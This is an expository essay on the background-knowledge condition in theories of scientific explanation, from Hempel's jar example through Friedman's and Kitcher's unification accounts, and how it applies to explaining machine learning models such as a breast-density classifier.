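# Background knowledge as a condition for explaining machine learning models

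## What it means to link an explanation to background knowledge

Philosophers of science have long tried to say what turns an answer to a "why" question into an explanation. One of their stock examples is a metal screw top that is stuck on a glass jar but comes off easily after a short while in warm water. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, explained that metal expands more than glass for the same rise in temperature, so the lid grows more than the neck of the jar. The lid is also hotter than the glass for a while, which widens the gap further.

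Someone who says "The warm water did it" is only reporting what happened before the lid loosened. The fuller account explains why it loosened by connecting the event to facts about heat and metal that people already knew and that also apply to railway tracks. Many philosophers think every explanation must connect what it explains to other accepted knowledge, a requirement called the background-knowledge condition. The condition now matters in practice in machine learning, where engineers can build programs that predict well while putting very little knowledge of the subject into them, and where researchers in a field called interpretability try to explain what those programs do.

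In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) supplied two terms that philosophers still use. The explanandum is the sentence describing what needs explaining, and the explanans is the set of sentences that explain it. For the jar, some of these sentences state particular facts: the jar is glass, the lid is metal, the lid fitted tightly at room temperature, and somebody then put it in hot water. The others state general laws about how much each material expands, how well metal conducts heat, and how heat passes from a warmer body to a cooler one. The explanandum has to follow logically from the facts and laws together, and not from the facts alone.

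People rarely state all the background knowledge their explanations depend on. Someone who says a lump of sugar disappeared "because" it was put in hot tea leaves out the chemistry. Hempel and Oppenheim saw no great harm in this, since the missing parts could be filled in. They were stricter about a critic who attributes the peculiarities of an artist's work to a neurosis. That explanation looks similar, but nobody knows the laws that would complete it.

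Hempel and Oppenheim required the laws in an explanation to be true. They argued that if strong evidence were enough, an account could be a correct explanation at one time and stop being one later, when new evidence counted against it. They also quoted the philosopher Ducasse, who wrote of an "already known law of connection", but requiring a law to be known is different from requiring it to be true. By 1962 Hempel doubted the argument for truth, and he kept both the notion of a true explanation and that of an explanation that a given body of evidence confirms to some degree. The background-knowledge condition is closer to the second notion because it concerns what people accept at a given time, so the same explanation can meet it today and fail it in ten years. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) similarly accept that which theories count as intelligible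 depends on the context and changes over time.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples in order to predict new ones. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through a small case with an imagined researcher, Laura, and real records from Portuguese schools, where marks run from 0 to 20. Laura wants to know how students' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She begins with a straight line:

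predicted mathematics mark = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese mark − 12.55)

Laura's model predicts a mathematics mark of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese mark, 12.55, and each further point in Portuguese raises the prediction by 0.77. Because Laura used her background knowledge to choose the variables and the shape of the relation between them, she can read these numbers directly as claims about students.

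She then tries a neural network. This is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Laura's network has three layers:

prediction = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

Here x is the list of facts recorded about a student, each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and each σ is a fixed function. During training, a computer adjusts the weights and constants until the predictions fit the examples. The network's internal activity is the set of numbers that its units then produce for a particular student.

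The network cuts the average squared error on new students from 16.0 to 8.9, though part of the improvement must come from the extra attributes, since the line used only one and the network used all of them. But Laura can no longer tell what the model's numbers mean. A large weight in the first layer may raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights. Researchers in her position turn to post-hoc explanation, in which they train the model first and try to explain it afterwards. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes a common form, in which a simpler surrogate model approximates the original. A post-hoc method may cover the whole model or only a single prediction.

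Suppose the network predicts a mark of 7 for one student. Someone may ask why the network gave that output, or why the student is weak at mathematics. The first question is about the model, and the second is about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues call the corresponding goals model audit and scientific inference, and they complain that interpretability research often conflates them.

One finding can answer the first question well and the second badly. If the network predicts low marks for students who travel a long way to school, then travel time explains the output, whether or not a long journey affects a student's algebra. An auditor who suspects unfair treatment learns something important from this, but a teacher learns much less, because students with long journeys may differ from the rest in many other ways. Freiesleben and colleagues warn that, without additional assumptions, methods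 of this kind reveal associations, not causes.

The relevant background knowledge differs too. Explaining the student's mark draws on what teachers and psychologists know about learning, while explaining the output draws on arithmetic, how training works, and what researchers have found inside other networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the second task as finding out how a network computes useful answers, beyond knowing what it predicts. A short post-hoc explanation can mislead its reader, who will fill in the missing steps, as with the sugar in the tea, and will probably use knowledge about students when the missing steps are in a network.

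### Four readings of the condition

"Connect to accepted knowledge" is a loose phrase, and at least four requirements go under it:

1. The explanation belongs to a set of arguments that together unify what people know.
2. The explanation follows from accepted theory, or at least agrees with it.
3. Evidence from outside the model supports the pattern on which the model relies.
4. The explanation uses concepts that its audience already has.

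The jar explanation does well on reading 1. With other particulars filled in, the same few laws of heat also explain why the mercury in a thermometer drops briefly when someone puts it in hot water, because the glass tube warms and expands before the mercury does. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher built theories of explanation on this idea of explaining a lot with a little. Reading 1 depends on how much the whole set of arguments covers and how little it uses to do so, so nobody can check it by looking at a single argument.

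Reading 2 has a strong form, in which what is explained follows from background knowledge, as the loosening of the lid follows from the physics of heat. In its weak form, the explanation merely avoids contradicting that knowledge. This can still be useful. Beisbart (2025) reports in *Digging deeper with deep learning* that "consistency with known physics" is one of five aids to understanding that Jebeile, Lam and Räz proposed for climate models in 2020. Physicists explain Galileo's law of falling bodies by Newton's theory, yet Hempel points out that the theory strictly contradicts the law, because a falling body's acceleration increases slightly on the way down. If a good explanation can correct the knowledge it connects to, then reading 2, even in its strong form, cannot require agreement with everything people accept.

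Reading 3 applies when a model has found a pattern in its data and someone wants evidence for the pattern beyond the model's own success. For Laura, a separate study of how language skills affect mathematics would be such evidence. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Reading 3 matters a great deal for explanations of the world but rather little for explanations of an output, because whether the network relied on travel time doesn't depend on whether travel time matters in the world.

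Reading 4 concerns people. Mattioli and colleagues cite the view that what qualifies as an explanation depends on the learner's needs, goals and previous knowledge. Bower, Karlin and Dueck (1975) tested how much a familiar idea helps memory in *Comprehension and memory for pictures*. The paper begins with the sentence "The notes were sour because the seams split", which baffles people until they hear the word "bagpipe". The researchers showed 16 students 30 pairs of nonsensical drawings. Half of the students also heard a phrase that made sense of each pair, such as uncooked spaghetti followed by spaghetti and meatballs. When they later saw one drawing and had to sketch its partner, these students recalled 73% of the partners, against 44% for the others.

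In a follow-up by Bower and colleagues, four more students saw the drawings in reshuffled pairs and heard what each drawing showed, but nothing that related the two. They recalled about 8 of the 30 partners, fewer than the students who had heard no interpretation at all. The sample was tiny, the reshuffling itself may have confused the students, and remembering a picture is not the same as having an explanation. Still, the result suggests that names for the parts help little without a known relation between them, so familiar words alone are a weak version of reading 4.

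An explanation can pass on some readings and fail on others. Suppose a rival explanation of the jar is that the warm water dissolved some dried jam in the thread. Everyone has the concepts, so it passes on reading 4. It contradicts no physics, so it passes on the weak form of reading 2. The evidence against it, such as a perfectly clean jar that loosens just as well, is the kind that matters for reading 3.

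Explanations of networks can go wrong in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, warn of explanations that seem plausible at first but don't match the model's internals. A plausible explanation seems right to people, while a faithful one correctly describes what the model computes. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce an example of a single unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. The label "cat detector" would be easy to understand but incorrect for that unit.

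Researchers also disagree about how important this condition is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi work on mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that looks for causal steps inside a network. They hold that a valid explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and yield predictions that could fail. They treat a link to background knowledge as a reason to prefer one valid explanation to another, not as a requirement for validity. Their measures include P(E | B), the probability of an explanation E given the background theory B, and the length of E in bits when B can be taken for granted.

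Their measure of unification, on the other hand, leaves B out:

Unif(E) = the expected value of log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ]

The score is high when E connects the observations x₁, x₂, … with one another, beyond predicting each one individually. An explanation could score well without connecting to anything outside its own data, which is much less than reading 1 requires. So on this view, an isolated explanation of a network can be fully valid, though less credible than a connected one. Anyone who takes the background-knowledge condition seriously must say that the isolated explanation does not explain anything yet.

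### What a person needs in order to understand

The condition is most explicit in work on understanding. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) distinguish understanding from explanation on the grounds that a theory can explain a phenomenon, but it takes a person to understand one. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt wrote that understanding a phenomenon links it to "accepted items of knowledge". He also requires the explanation to come from a theory that is intelligible to the scientists who use it, meaning that they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. Background knowledge is both what the phenomenon is linked to and part of what enables scientists to use the theory.

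Beisbart condensed de Regt's account and several others into five conditions for understanding why something is the case. They follow the old analysis of knowledge as justified true belief:

- (E) an explanation;
- (T) its correctness;
- (B1) some acceptance of it;
- (B2) the ability to draw inferences with it;
- (J) a justification for accepting it.

For Beisbart, E covers arguments that lead to the explanandum, carry no irrelevant information and involve a law, a cause, a mechanism, or a form that unifies many cases. Readings 1 and 2 belong under E because nobody can recognise a law or a unifying form of argument from a single prediction. Beisbart's doubts about networks that forecast the weather start with E, since their users typically cannot tell whether the network contains such an argument.

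Whether an explanation is correct (T) depends on the world, not on what anyone knows, and Beisbart allows for heavy idealisation. But people can judge correctness only by the reasons they have, so the justification condition (J) brings in background knowledge, mostly as the outside evidence of reading 3. Accounts of understanding rarely state J, and the philosopher Alison Hills explicitly denies that one must know an explanation is right in order to understand. Beisbart still finds it natural to require some justification. That seems the better choice here, because without J, a person who guessed the right explanation by luck would meet the remaining conditions.

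De Regt's phrase bears most directly on B1. Beisbart reasons that if understanding links a phenomenon to accepted knowledge, then the explanation must be at least partly rooted in what the person accepts. But a scientist may accept on trust that a successful network contains the right explanation without having any idea what it is, much as you may trust that Berta knows where the party is without knowing it yourself. B2 excludes this scientist, who has no explanation to reason with. Someone who understands the jar example can work out that a glass lid on a metal jar would grip more tightly if both warmed up equally. This requires the concept of expansion, as in reading 4, and a fact or two about the materials.

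Beisbart wrote the list for explanations of phenomena in the world, but it also applies to explanations of a network's output. E is then an account of the computation, T amounts to faithfulness, and the best evidence for J comes from experiments on the network. Freiesleben and colleagues report that when researchers intervene on units that seem to represent a concept, the prediction generally does not change as expected. A label can therefore be easy to accept and reason with even though it lacks evidence and is perhaps false.

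## How unification accounts define explanation

Physicists use the motion of molecules to explain why water turns to steam when heated. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what anyone gains from such an explanation, since the behaviour of molecules is at least as puzzling as the behaviour of water. He answered that it reduces the total number of facts people have to accept without explanation, a gain nobody can see by looking at water and molecules alone.

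Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Physicists once accepted three separate facts about gases: how their pressure, volume and temperature are related (the Boyle–Charles law), how quickly they diffuse (Graham's law), and how much heat it takes to warm them. All three follow, within limits, from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. These laws also yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. Friedman thought that if the kinetic theory had yielded only the Boyle–Charles law, physicists would have replaced one brute fact with another and understood nothing more.

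On this view, an explanation has to improve the whole body of accepted knowledge, but it doesn't have to relate what it explains to something already familiar or understood. Friedman rejected the idea that explaining means reducing the unfamiliar to the familiar. Physicists explain ordinary reflections by electromagnetic waves, which are far less familiar, and most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them. He also rejected Michael Scriven's proposal that an explanation must relate its object to things a person already understands. Physicists explain a great deal in terms of fundamental particles, although nobody understands why those particles behave as they do.

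### Counting independent facts

To make this precise, Friedman needed a way to count facts. He represented background knowledge by a set K, which contains every law-like sentence the scientific community accepts and every law-like sentence that follows from those. K is infinite, so no explanation can reduce the number of sentences in it. Counting only logically independent sentences doesn't work either, because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law, or split a single law S into two, P and "if P then S", where P is some consequence of S.

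Friedman's way out was to look at people's grounds for accepting each sentence. One sentence is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the second. Splitting S into P and "if P then S" usually fails this test, because the only reason to believe "if P then S" may be that it follows from S. The rest of the definition builds on this idea:

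- A partition of S is a set of sentences that are together logically equivalent to S, each of them acceptable independently of S.
- S is K-atomic if it has no partition.
- The K-cardinality of a set, K-card, is the smallest number of K-atomic sentences that are together equivalent to the set.
- con(S) is the set of consequences of S that are acceptable independently of S.

A law S₁ then explains a law S₂ if S₂ belongs to con(S₁) and

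K-card(con(S₁) ∪ {S₁}) < K-card(con(S₁))

Adding the explaining law to a list of its own consequences must make the list shorter. Suppose the list contains four laws: the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws (counted as one). If the laws of mechanics are added, the other entries follow from them and the count drops to one, provided that mechanics counts as a single K-atomic law. A sentence that merely joins the four laws with "and" would leave the count at four, so the conjunction explains none of its parts. This is the right result, which Hempel and Oppenheim had not been able to get.

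In 1976 Philip Kitcher pointed out that the definition excludes too much. Under it, only K-atomic laws can explain anything, but some good explanations need two laws that people accept on separate grounds. For example, a gas cools when it expands without taking in heat. Explaining how its pressure falls requires both the first law of thermodynamics, because the energy to push outwards comes from the gas itself, and the Boyle–Charles law, which relates the lower temperature to pressure and volume. The conjunction of the two laws has an obvious partition, so by Friedman's definition it explains nothing. Friedman had loosened his definition so that adding an irrelevant law would not disqualify a good explanation, but this doesn't help here because neither law explains the fall in pressure alone.

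Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, accept that Kitcher's objection defeats the definition, and they repair it. They count only consequences whose derivation needs every non-logical term in the explaining sentence. The conjunction "F and G" entails F, but G is not needed for that derivation, so a conjunction still cannot explain its own parts. In the gas example both laws are needed, so their conjunction can explain the expansion.

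Roche and Sober think the main problem is independent acceptability. Two students could accept exactly the same laws on different evidence. One has read the astronomical and experimental evidence for Kepler's laws and for Galileo's law separately. The other has evidence only for Newton's laws and accepts the rest because they follow from Newton's. By Friedman's definition, Newton's laws explain Kepler's for the first student but not for the second. Roche and Sober object that whether one law explains another should not depend on what evidence a person has. A defender of the background-knowledge condition can let explanation vary somewhat between people, because the condition concerns what they accept. But these two students accept the same things, so the condition gives no reason to treat them differently.

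Roche and Sober also tried a version that depends only on whether there could be evidence for one sentence without the other, not on the actual evidence. This version is worse because it splits "All metal expands when heated" into a law about metal in Europe and a law about metal everywhere else, and splits every other generalisation in a similar way. No statement is then K-atomic, so none counts as explanatory.

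A more practical worry is that derivations often need bridging assumptions, such as one that relates the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules. If mechanics replaces two laws but needs a separate bridging assumption for each, the total number of assumptions rises from two to three.

### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher kept the idea of explaining a lot with a little, but instead of counting facts, he argued that scientists should use as few patterns of argument as possible. He introduced this theory in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and developed it in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). In his view, science advances understanding by "using the same patterns of derivation again and again". Someone who has memorised Newton's laws but can't do the textbook exercises therefore hasn't learned the part of the theory that matters, which is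 how to apply those patterns.

An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, filling instructions and a classification. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, each made by replacing some of the non-logical words in an ordinary sentence with letters. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where "homozygous" means having two copies of the same version of a gene (an allele). The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, here the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. The classification specifies which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

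Ducheyne, in *Newton's Notion and Practice of Unification*, reproduces the pattern that Kitcher gave for Newtonian mechanics when only one body is in question:

1. A force β acts on α.
2. α accelerates at γ.
3. A body's mass times its acceleration equals the force acting on it.
4. So the mass of α times γ equals β.
5. δ = θ.

The blank α stands for the name of a body, β for an expression for the force on it, and γ for an expression for its acceleration. In the last line, δ stands for the body's position and θ for a formula giving that position at each time. Lines 1 to 3 are premises, line 4 follows from them by substitution, and line 5 follows from line 4 by calculus.

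Suppose someone drops a ball of mass m from a height of 20 metres. The force is −mg, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared and the minus sign means downwards. Writing y for the height and t for the time, the acceleration is d²y/dt². Line 4 becomes m × d²y/dt² = −mg, the mass cancels, and solving the equation for a ball that starts at rest gives line 5:

y = 20 − ½gt²

The ball lands after about two seconds. If the same ball instead hangs on a spring that pulls it back with a force of −kx when it is a distance x from its resting point, line 4 becomes m × d²x/dt² = −kx. If someone pulls the ball a distance A from the resting point and lets go, line 5 is x = A cos(√(k/m) × t). The falling ball and the bobbing ball have different forces and formulas, but a student who can do one derivation already knows how to set up the other.

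The two derivations are substantially similar, and Kitcher calls the property of their pattern that guarantees this similarity "stringency". A pattern is more stringent when it is harder for an argument to count as an instance of it. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, contrasts Newton's mechanics with Aristotle's syllogisms. Any predicates and any name can fill the blanks in a syllogism such as "All A are B, x is A, so x is B", so an argument about lids and one about bishops can have the same form but nothing of interest in common. The Newtonian pattern accepts only quantities such as masses, positions and forces.

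Kitcher then defines which derivations explain. K is again the set of accepted statements, now including particular facts as well as laws, and he assumes that it is consistent and contains everything that follows from it. The definition goes through five steps:

1. Consider the different ways of deriving some members of K from others, and keep only those sets of derivations in which every step is valid and every premise belongs to K.
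2. For each set, find collections of argument patterns that generate all the derivations in it.
3. Discard any collection that someone is using selectively. A person who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars must also accept the derivation of the path of Venus that fits the same pattern.
4. For each set of derivations, choose the remaining collection of patterns that unifies best.
5. Compare the winners. The set of derivations with the best patterns is the explanatory store, E(K).

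Unifying power increases with the number of conclusions and the stringency of the patterns, and decreases with the number of patterns. Kitcher gives no formula for trading these off and admits that some bodies of belief may have no unique best answer. He holds that the derivations in the store cannot be judged "by considering them one-by-one". A valid derivation with true premises may explain nothing because of what other derivations are available. This is the strongest form of the background-knowledge condition, since K both supplies the premises and determines which arguments count as explanations.

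Genetics shows how such a pattern can grow. In the version that Kitcher attributes to Mendel, a trait depends on two versions of one gene, a dominant A and a recessive a, and a parent passes on either of its two copies with probability ½. If both parents are Aa, a quarter of their offspring should be aa and show the recessive trait. Later versions cover traits that depend on several genes, and then genes that tend to be inherited together because they are on the same chromosome. All these versions take as a premise which traits go with which combinations of genes. In the molecular version, biologists can derive part of this premise from DNA sequences and the proteins that cells make from them. The derivation is rarely complete (sickle-cell anaemia comes closest), because too little is known about how cells and embryos turn proteins into visible traits. An explanation can therefore acquire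 new links to background knowledge without losing the ones it had.

Ducheyne doubts that even Newton worked as Kitcher describes. To explain why the water at Batsha, a harbour in what is now Vietnam, stands still on certain days, Newton supposed that two equal tides reach it by different channels six hours apart and cancel out. Explaining the tides at another harbour would require different local facts. Ducheyne concludes that Newton was citing causes without following a standard argument pattern. One could reply that the pattern's blanks are there to be filled with local facts. This reply works well for the moon, where the complication is a second force, from the sun, provided the pattern covers several bodies. It works less well for Batsha, because a blank that accepts "whatever else matters in this harbour" would make the pattern much less stringent.

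### Flagpoles, empty patterns and coincidences

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Given the sun's angle, we can derive the shadow's length from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Both derivations use the same law of light, and Hempel's model does not distinguish between them, but only the first explains its conclusion.

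Kitcher replies by comparing whole sets of derivations. Scientists already have a pattern that derives an object's size from how it was made or grew. If they add a pattern that derives sizes from shadows, they have one more pattern and no new conclusions. If they use the shadow pattern instead of the old one, they can no longer derive the sizes of buried pipes or anything else that casts no shadow. In both cases the set becomes less unified, so E(K) excludes the derivation of the height from the shadow.

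Background knowledge can still make the shadow relevant. Bas van Fraassen imagined a tower whose builder chose its height so that its shadow would have a certain length. Kitcher accepts that in such a case the shadow's length helps answer why the tower is that high. But the answer derives the height from the builder's plans for the shadow, rather than from the shadow itself and the laws of light.

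I would not extend the same confidence to every asymmetry.

 

Newton's equations can be used to calculate past positions as well as future ones. Astronomers can therefore work out the date of an ancient eclipse from the moon's present position, using the same pattern they use to predict the next eclipse. But the moon's present position does not explain the ancient eclipse. Excluding such derivations does not reduce the number of patterns, so Kitcher's comparison gives no reason to exclude them.

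Patterns that are too permissive cause a different problem. The single pattern "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted statement, yields every member of K, so on a simple count nothing could unify better. The same goes for "God wants it to be the case that α, and whatever God wants is the case, therefore α", at least in a community that accepts the premises. Stringency is meant to deal with these patterns, because their blanks accept anything.

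A critic can restrict what fills the blanks, however, by requiring α to be a statement about gases. Kitcher therefore added a rule that a unification is spurious if relaxing a pattern's filling instructions, and keeping only its grammar, would let it yield any sentence at all. This rule also excludes the gas version. But it looks ad hoc, because it doesn't follow from the aim of getting many conclusions out of few patterns.

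Victor Gijsbers argued in 2007 that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. Empty patterns support the claim that it is not sufficient, because they appear to unify without explaining. To show that it is not necessary, Roche and Sober use the example of a rose and a fire hydrant that are both red. The right explanation traces these two facts to separate causes and treats the shared colour as a coincidence, so it explains them without unifying them.

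This refutes the idea that an explanation of several facts must unify them. It is a weaker objection to Kitcher's account, because the rose's colour can fit a pattern about plant pigments and the hydrant's can fit a pattern about paint, and each pattern has many other uses. Roche and Sober allow that unification might still be the key to how laws explain other laws.

Unification accounts have more difficulty with a mechanism that operates in only one kind of case. Suppose a meteorite contains a mineral that glows when wet, by a process that occurs in no other material. Deriving the glow from that process adds one pattern and one conclusion, which hardly unifies anything, but most people would say the process explains the glow. A unificationist can answer that the mineral presumably consists of ordinary atoms, so physicists could in time derive the process from laws with many other uses. If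 they could not, the unificationist has to deny that anyone has explained the glow. Whether to accept that denial is much the same question as whether to accept the background-knowledge condition.

James Woodward objected that Kitcher's theory is "winner-takes-all", meaning that only the best set of derivations explains. Friedman's definition doesn't have this consequence, because under it both the laws of mechanics and some deeper theory that entails them could explain the Boyle–Charles law. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, read Kitcher as allowing that derivations from a less unified set still explain but add less to understanding. They use this reading to defend the indefeasibility thesis, the claim that adding complexity to an explanation never stops it from being an explanation. Kitcher's own wording is stricter, because he requires an acceptable explanation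 to belong to E(K).

### Causal accounts and the role they leave to background knowledge

Causal accounts handle the flagpole case without comparing sets of arguments. For Wesley Salmon, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it. On Woodward's interventionist account, X helps explain Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by waiting for the sun to sink doesn't change the pole, so the pole's height helps explain the shadow's length and not the reverse. Nor do facts about the moon today explain an ancient eclipse, since nothing anyone does to the moon now can change that eclipse.

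These accounts don't need a set K in the definition of explanation. As Roche and Sober put it, "causal facts existed aplenty long before scientists discovered them", and one event could explain another without anybody knowing about either. People do need background knowledge to find out what the causes are. For example, to treat the sawing as an intervention on the height, someone has to know that saws don't affect the sun. Woodward's definition uses causal terms, so a person with no causal knowledge could not apply it. On these accounts, an isolated explanation can be correct and complete, although its supporters will struggle to show that it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take much the same position about networks.

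Kitcher bases causal judgments on explanations, rather than the reverse. He thinks that people count the shadow as depending on the pole because their community's tradition of successful, unifying explanation has taught them to order the facts that way. Part of the view's appeal is that causation then needs no special treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that empiricist standards, including a reluctance to take notions like necessity as basic, continued to shape theories of explanation after Hempel.

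Kitcher's best example against the causal view is the chemistry of the noble gases, such as helium and neon, which hardly ever form compounds. Chemists explain this by their full outer shells of electrons, which leave them no opportunity to transfer or share electrons. Each encounter between helium and another substance has its own detailed causal history, and full shells are only one feature of it. Chemists single out that feature because they have a general account of how elements combine. Kitcher argues that they could not have learned which feature mattered by tracing the causes in each case separately. He adds that mathematicians distinguish explanatory proofs from other proofs, although numbers don't cause anything.

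The example shows that background theory can guide the choice among causes, but not that causes depend on theory. An interventionist could say that full shells matter because atoms with different shells behave differently. On either view, a record of every multiplication that led to a network's output includes the causes but doesn't indicate which of them are worth mentioning.

In their 1994 account, Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert define understanding a phenomenon as knowing how it fits into one's background knowledge. They represent that knowledge as a corpus of the statements a person accepts and the inferences the person has mastered. An answer produces understanding if it connects the phenomenon to the corpus by such inferences and makes the corpus as a whole more unified. The second requirement excludes answers that connect one fact to the corpus but introduce several others that need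 explaining.

Because the corpus includes inferences, two people who accept the same statements can differ in what they understand. A physicist and a child may both believe that metal expands more than glass when heated, but only someone who can infer from this why heating a jar loosens its metal lid has fitted that fact into what they know. Kitcher's K belongs to a scientific community, whereas Schurz and Lambert's corpus can belong to one person. Their account is therefore better than Kitcher's for judging whether an explanation will help a particular user, though worse for judging whether science has explained something.

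### Unification as a probability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi replace derivations with probabilities, which makes it possible to give unification a number. Let x₁, x₂, … be observations and E an explanation. The probability that E gives to all the observations together is P(x₁, x₂, … | E). They split its logarithm into two parts. Descriptiveness adds up how well E predicts each observation separately:

Desc(E) = log P(x₁ | E) + log P(x₂ | E) + …

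Co-explanation is whatever remains:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ]

Their measure of unification is the average co-explanation over the observations one should expect if E is true. Unification is therefore a property of the explanation itself, unlike co-explanation, which can be calculated only after the data are observed.

For example, two porch lamps on neighbouring houses might each be on half the time. One explanation is that a single switch controls both, so they are always either both on or both off. One evening, both are on. Under the switch explanation, this has a probability of ½. Each lamp separately has a probability of ½ of being on, and the product of these two probabilities is ¼. The ratio of ½ to ¼ is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit, using logarithms to base 2. It would also be one bit if both lamps were off, so the unification score is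 one bit.

Two other explanations of the same evening make useful comparisons (all scores in bits):

| Explanation | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps are unrelated | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| One switch controls both | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both lamps are always on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last explanation predicts the evening perfectly but scores zero for co-explanation, because when each observation is already certain, learning one adds no information about the other. Newton's laws, together with exact starting positions and forces, make every later position certain, so they would also score zero, however many planets they covered. They score above zero only when something is uncertain. For instance, if nobody knew the strength of gravity, timing one falling ball would help to predict the next. Unlike Kitcher's account, the formula ignores the number of argument patterns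 and measures how much information the observations give about one another if E is true.

Background theory B enters separately, through the prior probability P(E | B). If E by itself settles how probable the data are, Bayes' theorem combines the parts as follows:

log P(E | x, B) = log P(E | B) + Desc(E) + CoEx(E) − log P(x | B)

The last term is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose the switch has a rival, a ghost who always turns the lamps on and off together. The ghost also gets one bit, because it links the two lamps as tightly as the switch does. But given what people know about wiring and ghosts, the switch might have a prior probability of one in ten and the ghost one in a million. Ten evenings of matching lamps would multiply the support for both by 1,024 relative to the hypothesis that the lamps are unrelated, and the switch would still be 100,000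 times more probable than the ghost.

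## A breast-density classifier and the dispute over its weights

Radiologists sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into four categories by how much dense tissue they see: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. Dense tissue raises the risk of breast cancer and can make tumours harder to spot. Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues report in *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (2022) that 38 American states require clinics to notify patients who have dense tissue, although radiologists' assessments of density vary widely.

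In *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*, Lehman, Yala and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to choose the density category, using 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women. They treated the category a radiologist had originally given each image as the correct answer, then tested the network on 8,677 further mammograms. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) report in *What is Interpretability?* that the network agreed with the radiologists on 77% of the test images, and on 87% when the only choice was between dense and non-dense. In routine use at a hospital, agreement rose to 90% and 94% respectively. Part of that rise may have come from the radiologists reviewing images that the network had already assessed.

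The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design with 18 layers. The first 17 are convolution layers. Each one slides small grids of weights across the image or the previous layer's output. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. The last layer produces a score for each category, and the program picks the category with the highest score.

A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights in its usual form, which chooses among 1,000 categories, and about 11.2 million with four categories. Most of them are in the last few convolution layers. One such layer takes in 512 sets of numbers and puts out another 512, with a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each pair of input and output sets. That makes 3 × 3 × 512 × 512, or about 2.4 million weights.

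### Deriving one classification from the weights

Erasmus and colleagues chose the density classifier to argue against the common assumption that networks become less explainable as they become more complex and accurate. They hold that Hempel's model of explanation applies to the classifier's outputs as it would to any other phenomenon. The laws in the explanans state how the weights turn an input into an output, and that the program assigns each image to the most probable category. The particular facts are the pixel values of one mammogram, and its category follows by deduction from the laws and these facts.

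An imaginary classifier that looks at only two pixels, p₁ and p₂, has the same structure:

dense score = 2p₁ + p₂ − 1

The classifier labels an image dense if the score is above zero. For an image with pixel values 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 2 × 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.2, so the answer is "dense". Anyone who accepts the formula and the pixel values has to accept the answer. The derivation for a real mammogram is also a deduction, though it has millions of weights and many more steps.

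Erasmus and colleagues' general claim is the indefeasibility thesis, that adding complexity to an explanation never stops it from being an explanation. For example, someone might explain why a steel ball rolls across a table towards a magnet by citing the law that magnets attract steel. A physicist could replace that law with several more detailed ones that together imply it, and add the table's friction and the ball's starting distance from the magnet. The new account would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow from true laws and facts. Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly for statistical explanations, and for explanations that cite causal processes or mechanisms.

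Erasmus and colleagues accept that the thesis allows some poor explanations. A person could explain why salt dissolves in water by giving the usual law and then adding that somebody had put a hex on the salt. The addition makes the explanation worse, but it is still an explanation. If the person instead replaced the usual law with "all and only hexed salt dissolves", it would no longer be an explanation, because the new premise contradicts accepted theory. So Erasmus and colleagues impose a background-knowledge condition, but only in the weak form of reading 2, on which an explanation must not contradict what people accept.

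They treat most of the trouble with neural networks as a problem of understanding. Like de Regt, they distinguish understanding from explanation because understanding also depends on the person. An engineer may understand an account that a radiologist or a patient can't follow. On this view, the derivation involving 11 million weights explains why the network classified a mammogram as dense, even though almost nobody understands it.

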